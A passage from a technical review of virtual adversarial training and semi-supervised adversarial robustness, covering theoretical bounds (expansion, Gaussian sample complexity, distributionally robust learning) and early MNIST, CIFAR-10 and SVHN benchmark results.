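The theorem, though, is about an idealised penalty, which is defined on the true distribution of inputs, as if unlabelled points were unlimited, and counts how often any small perturbation changes the predicted label. VAT uses a finite sample, replaces the count with the KL divergence and checks a single perturbation of each point. Kim and colleagues offer VAT as a differentiable substitute for the idealised penalty, but the proof does not cover the substitution.

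### The expansion assumption

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study training on labels that are partly wrong. An ordinary model trained on the labelled points predicts a label for each unlabelled point, and this prediction, called a pseudo-label, is treated as the true label. A second model is then trained to fit the pseudo-labels, with a consistency penalty that discourages it from changing its prediction when a point is moved slightly.

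Their result needs two assumptions about the data. Two inputs are neighbours if small allowed alterations of both can reach a common point. Expansion says that, within a class, the neighbourhood of any small enough set of inputs holds at least *c* times as much probability as the set itself. Separation says that only a small share μ of inputs lie so close to another class that an allowed move changes the true class. Under these assumptions, the second model satisfies

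clean error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ.

With *c* = 6, a pseudo-label error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 4.2%. At *c* = 3 the first factor equals 1 and the bound gives no improvement, so the theorem requires *c* > 3. It also requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and *c* cannot exceed the reciprocal of the highest pseudo-label error rate in any class.

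In the example of 3s and 7s, suppose that 5% of the 3s are wrongly pseudo-labelled "7" and that *c* = 6. A perfectly consistent model that repeats this mistake must also output "7" for all the neighbours of those pictures, which make up at least 6 × 5% = 30% of the 3s. At least 25% of the 3s are therefore neighbours with the correct pseudo-label, and the model's output differs from the pseudo-label on all of them. A model that labels every 3 correctly differs from the pseudo-labels on only 5% of the 3s. This model has the lower objective, so training corrects the wrong pseudo-labels.

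Expansion can hold for the full distribution even when it fails badly for the training sample. In one of the paper's examples, each class is a bell-shaped cloud in *d* dimensions with variance 1/*d* in each coordinate. With moves of length up to 1/(2√*d*), the expansion factor is 1.5 for sets up to half a class, and tripling the move length raises it to 6 for sets up to 16% of a class. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, points are neighbours at the shorter length if they are within 0.018 of each other, but two random points from one class are about 1.4 apart. No two training pictures are neighbours, so a method that passes labels between nearby training points cannot spread any labels.

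A network can still succeed because training it to be consistent around the sampled points also constrains it elsewhere. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of unlabelled points needed grows only polynomially when a network can separate the classes with a wide margin, whereas earlier analyses needed a number exponential in the input dimension. The margin here measures how much one can disturb the network's layers before its answer changes. A network that carves out a small separate region around each labelled point probably has a thin margin, in which case the bound guarantees little about its error.

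Their experiments support the role of both ingredients. They trained models on one labelled image collection and adapted them to another without labels. Moving from plain MNIST digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, pseudo-labels alone gave 60.7% accuracy, and adding the VAT penalty raised it to 79.8%. Moving from STL-10 photographs to CIFAR-10, VAT added only 0.3 points. A version with VAT, a margin penalty and entropy minimisation but no pseudo-labels scored 28.9% on the coloured digits, far below the 57.3% of a model with no adaptation. A model can make the same prediction across a whole cluster and still be wrong, so training also needs something that ties the cluster to the right class. Most of these results come from single runs.

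Other guarantees for self-training also require a decent starting model. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes one in which the number of unlabelled points needed grows in proportion to the number of input variables, if the starting model's error is below a fixed constant. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the consistency guarantee to performance measures that are not simple averages over examples.

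### Points that fall outside the data

Kim and colleagues' second explanation of VAT builds on their result that the worst direction leads towards the decision boundary. If the classifier is already reasonably good, its boundary runs through sparse regions, so a moved point often lands where there is no data. An earlier method, Bad GAN, generates such "bad" samples so that the classifier learns where the gaps in the data are, but it needs two extra networks. VAT gets them with little extra computation by moving points in the worst direction.

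Their method, FAT, uses each direction for the VAT penalty and also to move the point a separately chosen distance, where it trains the network to give every class a low score. The two aims are compatible because lowering all the class scores by the same amount leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Since each class scores high on its own cluster and low in the gaps, the boundaries fall in the gaps. On MNIST, FAT matched VAT's accuracy with a seventh of the training epochs (passes through the data).

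This account holds only if the classifier is already good. Early in training, the boundary may cut through a dense cluster, in which case the "bad" samples are ordinary data. Kim and colleagues handle this by gradually raising the weight of the new term from zero and discarding any moved point that the model still classifies confidently.

### Correct extra points can raise clean error

The main objection is that a smoothness constraint can be true and still make the fit worse. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) built a problem with one input variable, which is nearly always a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The true value at each whole number is the number itself, and it stays the same for inputs slightly to either side, so the true function is a staircase that crosses a straight line at every whole number.

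With 40 training points, ordinary training fits roughly the straight line, which is right almost everywhere that matters. Adversarial training also has to fit a flat step around each training point. The resulting curve has the right shape near those points but is wrong at whole numbers missing from the sample, so its clean error is higher even though every constraint it satisfies is correct. With 25,000 points, the sample covers all the whole numbers and adversarial training becomes the better method. Plain data augmentation does similar harm in small samples. When the true function is flat, adversarial training helps at every sample size.

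Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, repeated the staircase with cubic splines, smooth curves chosen to bend as little as possible, and then explained the effect in linear regression. In an example with three inputs, the true weights are 2, 0 and any third value. The one labelled point, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight, so a model fitted with the smallest possible weights sets the other two to 0. Adding a correct point, (1, 1, 0), whose true value is 2, changes those two weights to 1 and 1. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away.

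Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the population, because clean error weights each squared mistake by that variance.

| Fit | Clean error, equal variances | Clean error, second input varies ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled point only | 4 | 4 |
| With the correct extra point | 2 | 11 |
| With the extra point, kept close to the first fit on unlabelled inputs | 2 | 0.36 |

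The general theorem splits the change in clean error into a gain from the information the extra points provide and a second term, which can be a loss, from side effects in directions those points don't constrain. The loss cannot outweigh the gain if all inputs vary equally and independently, or if the points together determine every weight. The paper also proves that clean error can rise by a large amount only if the true function is more complex than the ordinary fit.

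This applies to consistency penalties as well as to labelled copies. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that once a model fits the labelled points exactly, the adversarial loss on them becomes a consistency penalty that doesn't depend on the labels. On CIFAR-10, they list a multi-step extension of VAT that uses unlabelled images only for consistency and reaches 83.2% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. That run used perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, a size chosen for adversarial robustness, and ordinary training already had enough labels to do well. The result is therefore weak evidence about VAT with few labels and a perturbation size tuned for clean error.

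### Anchoring to the ordinary model

The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, keeps the constraint from the extra point. Among the weights that satisfy it, the remedy picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the unequal case, these weights are 1.82 and 0.18. The unlabelled inputs show which features vary most, and so which mistakes in the weights increase ordinary error most.

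Robust self-training does this for general models by training an ordinary model on the labelled points, using it to pseudo-label the unlabelled points, and then training a robust model on all the points with the pseudo-labels fixed. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. VAT has no such fixed target because it uses the current model's own prediction, which changes during training.

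The guarantee held only partly on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 unlabelled images, robust self-training raised the clean accuracy of PGD-based adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of ordinary training. For small perturbation sizes, it beat ordinary training at every training-set size tested. It also beat ordinary training when the perturbations were rotations and shifts, by 95.8% to 94.6%.

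The 2019 paper found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrows as labelled data grow, as in the staircase. This suggests that the gap comes from a shortage of data, whereas the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed persists with unlimited data. The two groups report different results on MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training shrinks to nothing as the sample grows but does not become a loss, and they attribute the difference between the groups' results to how they initialised the network.

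### Limiting the adversary with unlabelled points

Unlabelled data can also limit an adversary that is too strong. In distributionally robust learning, the adversary may replace the labelled sample with any distribution within a set Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The model minimises its loss on the worst such distribution. If the set distance is large enough to include the true distribution, this worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss on new data.

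With few labels, that radius has to be very large. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast-cancer dataset. Its confidence fell to 0.5, which is chance level, at a radius far smaller than the distance to the real test data. The radius that gave the best predictions was about 1% of that distance. The monograph *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes the same problem for medium-sized samples.

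Frogner and colleagues excluded unrealistic distributions by limiting the adversary to those whose inputs match the unlabelled data and whose class frequencies lie within given limits. They computed guarantees for several two-class datasets, with the radius set to include the true distribution. Even with up to 1,000 labels, the usual method guaranteed no better than chance on all but one dataset. On every dataset, the restricted version gave a useful guarantee at label counts where the usual method gave none.

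In *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Kang (2017) let the adversary move probability only onto the labelled points and two copies of each unlabelled input, one with each possible label. If it could move probability anywhere, the problem would reduce to methods such as regularised logistic regression, whose penalty depends only on the weights.

The same is true of VAT in linear regression. VAT's adversary starts at the unlabelled points but can move anywhere within ε, and the starting point makes no difference to a linear model, so the unlabelled points don't affect the fit. They can affect it under Blanchet and Kang's method, whereas VAT's adversary is unrestricted within ε, because their adversary must land on observed inputs.

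### Bounds from 2026

Recent theory has concentrated on penalties with random alterations. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, links two unlabelled points more strongly the more likely they are to arise as altered copies of the same input, and penalises squared differences in the model's scores across the links. With *n* labels, the expected error is at most

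*C*/*n* + *R*,

where *R* is proportional to the total strength of links between points of different classes. Going from 100 to 400 labels cuts the first term to a quarter, while the usual supervised rate of 1/√*n* would only halve it. *C* grows with the number of separate groups that the links form, and the fast rate requires groups of similar size.

The bound covers error on the same unlabelled points used in training. It also averages over random alterations, so it describes data augmentation and RPT better than it describes VAT's worst-case search. In Oberman's controlled experiment, the training loss did not fall below *R*, but the classification error kept falling as labels were added.

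*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a bound from the cost of moving one set of points onto another and checks it against measured error. The image classification tests included four semi-supervised methods trained with 2% of the labels, among them the consistency methods FixMatch and Mean Teacher, but not VAT. The rank correlation between bound and error was at least 0.7 in 75% of all cases, so the bound is useful for ranking models.

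### Which assumptions real data can test

The condition on pseudo-labels is the easiest to test. Held-out labelled examples give an estimate of the error in each class, though with 20 examples and an error near 20%, the estimate is uncertain by about nine percentage points. A person can also check separation by looking at moved pictures and counting how many have changed class. Oberman notes that a small labelled sample is enough to estimate *R*, so one can compare alterations before paying for more labels.

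Expansion is much harder to test, because it concerns the whole distribution and every small subset of it. Wei and colleagues used an image generator as a stand-in for the distribution. They trained a classifier on generated pictures in ten classes, and it got 6.3% wrong. For 20% of a fresh sample, a search found a misclassified picture nearby, so the neighbourhood of the mistakes was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes. With that factor, their bound is 5.7% plus the separation term. Self-training with VAT reduced the error to 4.3%, and it fixed nearby mistakes more often than distant ones. The search examined one set of mistakes in generated images, so it supports expansion but does not establish it for photographs.

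In distributionally robust learning, computing a radius that includes the true distribution requires the full labelled dataset, which is unavailable in practice. Frogner and colleagues suggest using the largest radius that keeps the model's median confidence on unlabelled points above a threshold, and a threshold of 0.7 was often sufficient in their experiments.

The staircase depends on how much each input varies and on whether the true function is more complex than the ordinary fit. Unlabelled points show the first, but a handful of labels cannot show the second. The direct test is to compare clean error with and without the penalty on held-out labelled points, but those labels could otherwise have been used for training.

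## Theory: how many labels robustness needs

A classifier can resist attacks on its training set and still fail under attack on new inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against a projected gradient attack. It correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They suspected that a dataset large enough for clean accuracy might be too small for robustness, and built a simple data model to calculate how many samples each requires.

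### The two-class Gaussian model

The model has two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. An input *x* has *d* coordinates and equals its label *y* times a fixed vector θ, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √*d*, so its typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times *d*^(1/4).

The learner averages *y* × *x* over its labelled points, uses the average as a weight vector, and classifies by the sign of the weighted sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a single labelled point is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For robust error, the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. For ε up to 1/4, the same learner needs on the order of ε²√*d* labelled points to bring robust error down to 1%. With fewer than about ε²√*d*/ln *d* points, no learner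 does appreciably better than guessing.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives exact formulas for both errors of a linear classifier in this model, which let us calculate the gap. In the table, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, ε is 1/4, and the noise is set so that one labelled point gives a clean error of 1%.

| Coordinates *d* | Noise σ | Robust error with one labelled point | Labelled points for 1% robust error |
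|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4.8 | about 49% | about 5 |
| 1 million | 20.7 | about 100% | about 30 |
| 100 million | 65.6 | about 100% | about 210 |

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, clean accuracy in the model needs one label and robustness needs only five. The model proves that robustness can need more data than clean accuracy, and that the difference grows with dimension, but it gives a poor estimate of the difference for real photographs.

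### Where the gap comes from

With 3,072 coordinates and one labelled point, each weight is the true value (1 or −1) plus noise of about 4.8. On a clean input, the noise has random signs and mostly cancels, leaving a score of about 1 per coordinate in favour of the right class. An attacker can lower the score by ε = 0.25 times the absolute value of each weight, and absolute values don't cancel. They average 3.9, almost all of it noise, so the attack removes 0.25 × 3.9 = 0.98 per coordinate, nearly the whole score. With five labelled points, the average drops to 1.9 and the attack removes only 0.48.

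The formula follows from the same argument. Averaging *n* points leaves noise of σ/√*n* in each weight, and ε times that noise must stay below the signal, which is about 1. So *n* must exceed roughly ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√*d* because σ² is on the order of √*d*.

The proof that no other learner can avoid needing more labels assumes that θ is random, with independent Gaussian coordinates. After seeing the samples, a learner can compute a vector *z*, a shrunken sample mean, such that new inputs of class +1 look like a Gaussian cloud around *z* and new inputs of class −1 look like the same cloud around −*z*. An attacker who subtracts *z* from the first kind and adds it to the second makes the two clouds identical, and every classifier is then wrong half the time. The attack is allowed as long as no coordinate of *z* exceeds ε in size. A typical coordinate is about √(*n*/(σ² + *n*)),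 but the largest of *d* coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 ln *d*), which is why the bound contains a logarithm. For a million coordinates and the noise in the table, this argument shows that every learner with one labelled point has an expected robust error of at least 40%. At three points it shows almost nothing, while the averaging method needs about 30, so the logarithm leaves a large gap between the lower bound and what the averaging method needs.

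The gap also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class vector slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robustness. But if a classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one labelled point is then enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST is close to this case because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

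### The part of robust error that needs no labels

If a model gets an altered input wrong, then either it got the original wrong or its answer changed between the two. Counting over all inputs gives

robust error ≤ clean error + share of inputs whose predicted class some allowed change alters.

The last term measures smoothness and contains no labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) both start from this inequality. The inequality resembles the split of robust error into clean error and boundary error that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed. Boundary error counts only inputs that the model gets right, so measuring it requires labels. The smoothness term also counts inputs that the model gets wrong if its answer can change,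 so it is a little larger, and the sum becomes an upper bound on robust error instead of equalling it.

The smoothness term also accounts for most of the robust error. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the time with 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 are mistakes on clean images and 41 are correct predictions that an attack changes. Unlabelled data can in principle reduce the 41, but reducing the 13 requires labels.

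VAT's penalty is a differentiable substitute for the smoothness term. The inequality requires the worst change, but VAT searches for it with a single gradient step, so a small VAT penalty doesn't imply a small smoothness term. Zhai and colleagues note that their many-step algorithm becomes almost identical to VAT when cut to one step, and that the one-step version had robust accuracy near zero on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels.

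Their theorem also accounts for having only a finite labelled sample. The clean error on the true distribution is at most the training error, plus a measure of how flexible the model family is, plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of labels and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For 4,000 labels and δ = 5%, the last term is 6.4 percentage points. The theorem's smoothness term is an average over the true distribution of inputs, so the theorem does not give a sufficient number of unlabelled points. To find one, Zhai and colleagues returned to the Gaussian model, as Uesato and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues did independently in the same year.

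### One label and many pseudo-labels

Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled point is enough for a robust error of at most 1% if there are also about ε²√*d* unlabelled points, the same order as the number of labelled points in the supervised case. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Use the one labelled point as a classifier, and let it pseudo-label every unlabelled point.
2. Average pseudo-label × input over the unlabelled points, and use the average as the final weight vector.

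The proof starts from the one-point classifier, which is at least 99% accurate, so nearly all pseudo-labels are right and the average points nearly along θ. But each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own input, so the averaged noise is no longer Gaussian. Uesato and colleagues handle this by bounding the sum for every possible pattern of signs at once. This bound introduces a large constant, and the theorem requires 256ε²√*d* unlabelled points. At ε = 1/4 this is about 890 for 3,072 coordinates and 16,000 for a million.

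The proof also limits the noise to *d*^(1/4)/32, which is 0.23 for 3,072 coordinates. With so little noise and coordinates of ±1 in θ, the single labelled point is enough to give a robust classifier. At ε = 1/4, it remains enough up to about 600 million coordinates. The theorem therefore establishes how the requirement grows, but its constants shouldn't be applied to image datasets.

Carmon and colleagues analyse the same procedure but allow a much worse starting classifier. They set the noise so that *n*₀ labelled points give a clean error of at most one third. Reaching a robust error of 0.1% then takes 4*n*₀ε²√(*d*/*n*₀) labelled points, or *n*₀ labelled points and 288*n*₀ε²√(*d*/*n*₀) unlabelled ones, provided that ε²√(*d*/*n*₀) is large enough. With *n*₀ = 10, a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, this means about 790 labelled points, or 10 labelled and about 57,000 unlabelled.

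Pseudo-labels can be good enough even when a third of them are wrong. The correctly labelled two thirds of the points pull the average towards θ and the rest pull it away, which leaves θ/3 plus noise. A linear classifier's answers don't depend on the length of its weight vector, so the shrinkage does no harm once there are enough points to average the noise away. This takes about nine times as many points as correct labels would, because the signal is a third as strong. The proof allows for a signal only a sixth as strong, which accounts for a factor of 36 in the constant.

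The same reasoning applies when only a fraction α of the unlabelled points come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. The signal in the average is multiplied by α but the noise doesn't shrink, so the number of unlabelled points has to grow by a factor of 1/α². If half are relevant, the 57,000 points rise to 228,000. If a tenth are relevant, they rise to 5.7 million, of which 570,000 are relevant. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, apart from the constant, self-training cannot succeed with fewer points.

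Neither theorem applies to the VAT objective, because both concern fixed pseudo-labels, whereas VAT's target changes during training. Uesato and colleagues propose a variant with VAT's moving target and a many-step search, but their theorem doesn't cover it. The procedures in the theorems use no adversary. They only estimate θ more precisely, and in this model a precise estimate is automatically robust. The theorems are good evidence that labels aren't what limits robustness in this setting, but they offer little guidance on which penalty to use on real data.

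### One label and a principal component

Zhai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without pseudo-labels. Across both classes, the unlabelled inputs have variance *d* + σ² along θ and σ² in every direction perpendicular to it. The direction of greatest variance, the first principal component, therefore estimates θ up to its sign. The one labelled point then determines the sign, which is whether the estimate points towards class +1 or class −1. The proof ends by bounding the robust error in terms of the angle between the estimate and θ.

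The method achieves a robust error of at most 1% for ε up to 1/2, using one labelled point and on the order of *d* unlabelled points. That number of unlabelled points is far larger than ε²√*d*. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, the two quantities are a million and about 60, before constants. The advantage is that the method learns almost everything from the unlabelled points before it uses any label, much as under the cluster assumption, where labels only name the clusters.

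### A distributionally robust objective from VAT's authors

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) proposes an objective that does come with a guarantee. Maeda and two of the other co-authors, Koyama and Miyato, also worked on VAT. The paper extends distributionally robust learning, where the adversary shifts the whole data distribution within a set distance. Najafi and colleagues object that the adversary in Blanchet and Kang's version can only move probability onto observed inputs, so they let theirs move every training point, labelled or not, in any direction.

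For a labelled point, the objective uses an adversarial loss, found by moving the point to maximise the model's loss minus a penalty, weighted by γ, for the distance moved. For an unlabelled point, it computes this loss for every possible label and combines the results into a single number. If there are two possible labels with adversarial losses 0.2 and 2.0, for example, a setting λ controls how those two values are combined.

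| λ | Combined loss | Weight on the label with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.20 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| +∞ | 2.00 | 0 |

Negative λ is optimistic and favours the label with the lowest loss under the current model. When λ = −∞ and points cannot be moved, the method reduces to ordinary pseudo-labelling. Positive λ is pessimistic and trains mostly on the label with the highest loss. VAT has no such parameter, and it needs much less computation because its search for a perturbation doesn't go through the labels one by one. With ten classes and a tenth of the points labelled, Najafi and colleagues' method takes up to 9.1 times as long as its fully supervised counterpart.

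According to their theorem, the loss under the worst distribution within reach is at most the training objective plus terms that shrink as the total number of points grows. The bound holds only if the labelled fraction is at least a threshold they call the minimum supervision ratio. This threshold is low when the inputs carry a lot of information about the labels, as under the cluster assumption, and the model family can express that relation. Raising λ lowers the threshold, to zero at λ = +∞, but it also loosens the bound by raising the training objective.

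It is less clear whether the unlabelled points tighten the guarantee. For a family of classifiers with finite capacity, the complexity term is at most a constant times (√η + *K*√(1 − η))/√*n*, where η is the labelled fraction, *K* the number of classes and *n* the total number of points. Without the unlabelled points, the bracketed factor would be 1/√η. Including them therefore gives a smaller bound only if *K* is below √((1 − η)/η), which for ten classes means that fewer than about one point in a hundred is labelled. These are upper bounds, and training may well do better than they suggest. In the paper's tests, the method beat VAT under attack on SVHN, while on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the ranking depended on the attack.

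### Which problems unlabelled points help with

The Gaussian model is one distribution. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, ask the question for every distribution at once, given a family of classifiers and a region of allowed changes around each input. The answer turns on three measures of how rich the family is:

- The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way.
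- VC_U asks for the same thing, but each classifier must also give a single answer over the whole region around each point. It is never larger than the VC dimension.
- RS_U lies between the two. Here each point must lie within reach of two other inputs, and for every labelling some classifier must answer "+" throughout the region around one of them or "−" throughout the region around the other, as the labelling demands.

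A supervised learner needs a number of labels that grows at least with RS_U. Attias and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled points, the number of labels needs to grow only with VC_U, up to logarithms. This requires about as many unlabelled points as a supervised method would need labelled ones. Some families have VC_U = 0 and arbitrarily large RS_U, so a constant number of labels is enough where a supervised learner would need arbitrarily many. A more ordinary example is linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with Euclidean changes of up to 0.1. VC_U is then 100 regardless of the number of coordinates, while the VC dimension for 3,072 coordinates is 3,073.

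Their algorithm is another form of self-training. It first marks a classifier as mistaken wherever its prediction isn't constant over the allowed region, because the adversary can force an error there. It then learns from the labelled points within this restricted family, pseudo-labels the unlabelled points, and runs a robust supervised learner on the result. The restriction reduces the relevant measure from the VC dimension to VC_U. Without an adversary, there is no comparable distribution-free gap between supervised and semi-supervised learning.

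All of this assumes that some classifier in the family has zero robust error. If the best one has robust error *b*, the same small number of labels guarantees only about 3*b*. Reaching *b* takes at least on the order of RS_U labels again, even for a learner that knows the distribution of inputs exactly. For some problems, no learner can get below 1.5*b* with on the order of VC_U labels. The zero-error assumption matters a lot in practice. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has a robust error of about 26%, and if that were the best achievable, the guarantee would be about 79%. Attias and colleagues left open which factor between 1.5 and 3 is the best possible.

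### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few samples, adversarial training can raise clean error, as in the staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it can also raise robust error compared with ordinary training.

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate alone determines the class and equals +*r*/2 or −*r*/2. The other coordinates are noise. The attacker may move only the first coordinate, by less than *r*/2, so the attack weakens the useful signal without changing the true class. They call such attacks directed, and give motion blur on a flying bird or a mask over part of an object as real examples. There are fewer training points than coordinates, and the learner picks the linear classifier that separates the training points by the widest margin.

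With *r* = 12, 1,000 coordinates, 50 training points, noise of 1 and an attack of size 4.5, their formula gives a robust error of about 2% for ordinary training and about 30% for adversarial training. Adversarial training fits the points as if the useful coordinate were 1.5 instead of 6. With only 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, the noise coordinates also happen to separate the classes, by a margin of about 4.4. Adversarial training therefore relies mainly on the noise, while ordinary training relies mainly on the useful coordinate.

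In the limit where the training attack reaches *r*/2, the classifier ignores the useful coordinate. No allowed change can alter its answers, so the smoothness term is zero, but the classifier is wrong half the time. Reducing the smoothness term does not help if clean error rises faster, and this is the main risk in using the inequality above as a guide to training.

The theorem assumes correct labels and fewer points than coordinates, and it applies to directed attacks and to attacks with a small total change summed over coordinates. It doesn't cover VAT, whose Euclidean perturbation can go in any direction. The harm fades as the sample grows, and on subsets of CIFAR-10 with masked patches, adversarial training overtook ordinary training once there were enough images. Unlabelled points with mostly correct pseudo-labels enlarge the sample, so they would probably reduce the harm, though the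 theorem doesn't treat that case.

### Unlabelled points from a slightly different source

Unlabelled data rarely come from exactly the same source as the labelled data. In Carmon and colleagues' analysis, the irrelevant points carry no signal and only increase the number of unlabelled points needed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) instead studies unlabelled points from a shifted version of the same two classes, replacing θ with a different vector. It finds that these points can still close the gap between clean and robust sample sizes. In some settings they give a lower robust error than the same number of points from the original source.

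This can happen because θ is not always the best weight vector under attack. If a coordinate of θ is only 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the attacker can reverse it, so the most robust classifier gives that coordinate no weight. Shifted data in which the coordinate is already near zero would then lead the learner closer to the robust optimum than the original data would.

*Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (2023), by Najafi, Saberi and others, studies *m* labelled points and *n* slightly shifted unlabelled ones, again from two Gaussian classes. Its bounds on clean and robust error improve on the labelled-only bounds once *n* is at least on the order of *m*²/*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates, and ignoring the constant, the number of unlabelled points needed for some improvement rises from about 3 with 100 labelled points to about 330 with 1,000 and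 about 33,000 with 10,000.

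## First benchmark experiments: adversarial direction against random noise

For linear regression, RPT with a larger α is equivalent to VAT, so only experiments on real networks can show whether finding the worst direction justifies an extra backpropagation. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced VAT, ran most of the early experiments. In 2015, they compared it with a weight penalty, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), random perturbations and adversarial training on their two 16-point toy problems, repeating each comparison 50 times with new points. Random perturbations gave a sensible decision boundary when the classes formed two crescents, but not when they formed two circles. Only adversarial training and VAT gave the right boundary on both problems, and their average test errors were much lower than the other methods'.

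### Training with every label

The fully labelled MNIST test used a network with four hidden layers of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 units. The network received the 784 pixels as a plain list, with no information about which pixels are neighbours, which rules out augmenting the data by shifting or rotating images. Miyato and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training images to choose ε for each method, and averaged the results of ten runs with different starting weights.

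Without a penalty, the network got 1.11% of the test digits wrong. RPT reduced this to 0.84%, adversarial training with a Euclidean bound to 0.71% and VAT to 0.64%. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points. On the 10,000 test images, VAT cut the mistakes from 111 to 64 and RPT cut them to 84, so enforcing consistency in random directions achieved more than half of VAT's gain.

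The test results for VAT and adversarial training differ by only seven images. The gap is larger than chance variation between starting weights would explain, but every run used the same test images. The two methods differ both in their target and in how they find the direction, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Tuning with 10,000 labels was reasonable here, since those labels were available for training anyway, but it means the result can't show how well anyone could choose ε with few labels.

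For CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, the researchers used a network with nine convolutional layers and dropout. They again tuned on 10,000 images but ran each method only three times. The error was 6.67% without a penalty, 6.30% with RPT and 5.81% with VAT. They chose a middling network so that they could credit any gain to the penalty. Ordinary training of much deeper networks had already given errors of 4.62% and 3.46%, and the researchers did not test whether VAT would lower them.

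### Training with few labels

In the few-label tests, Miyato and colleagues hid the labels of most images and used those images as unlabelled data. They repeated each experiment three times with different labelled samples. For MNIST they kept the four-layer network but added random noise to its hidden units, which stabilised training. For the photographs they used a small convolutional network. The table gives the mean test error and the standard deviation across runs.

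| Dataset and labels | RPT | VAT | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 0.84% (±0.03) | 0.64% (±0.05) | 24% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58% (±0.54) | 1.27% (±0.11) | 20% |
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% (±1.30) | 1.36% (±0.03) | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.30% (±0.04) | 5.81% (±0.02) | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% (±0.29) | 14.87% (±0.13) | 20% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% (±0.24) | 6.83% (±0.24) | 19% |

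VAT beat RPT every time, although with 1,000 MNIST labels the gap is within the variation across three runs. VAT's error was usually about a fifth lower than RPT's. With 100 MNIST labels the difference was fivefold, but part of that may come from the tuning. A ten-class model is sensitive to at most nine of the 784 input directions, so to second order RPT needs an ε at least nine times VAT's to apply the same penalty. The only ε search range listed for the few-label MNIST runs goes up to 10, whereas RPT's range in the fully labelled test went up to 50. With α fixed at 1, RPT may never have reached its best setting.

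Even so, random perturbations helped a great deal. In the 2015 experiments, a plain network trained on 100 labels got 21.98% of the test digits wrong. The same experiments show how the benefit of VAT shrinks as labels are added:

| MNIST labels | Plain network | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| 600 | 9.16% | 1.39% |
| 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| 3,000 | 4.32% | 1.25% |

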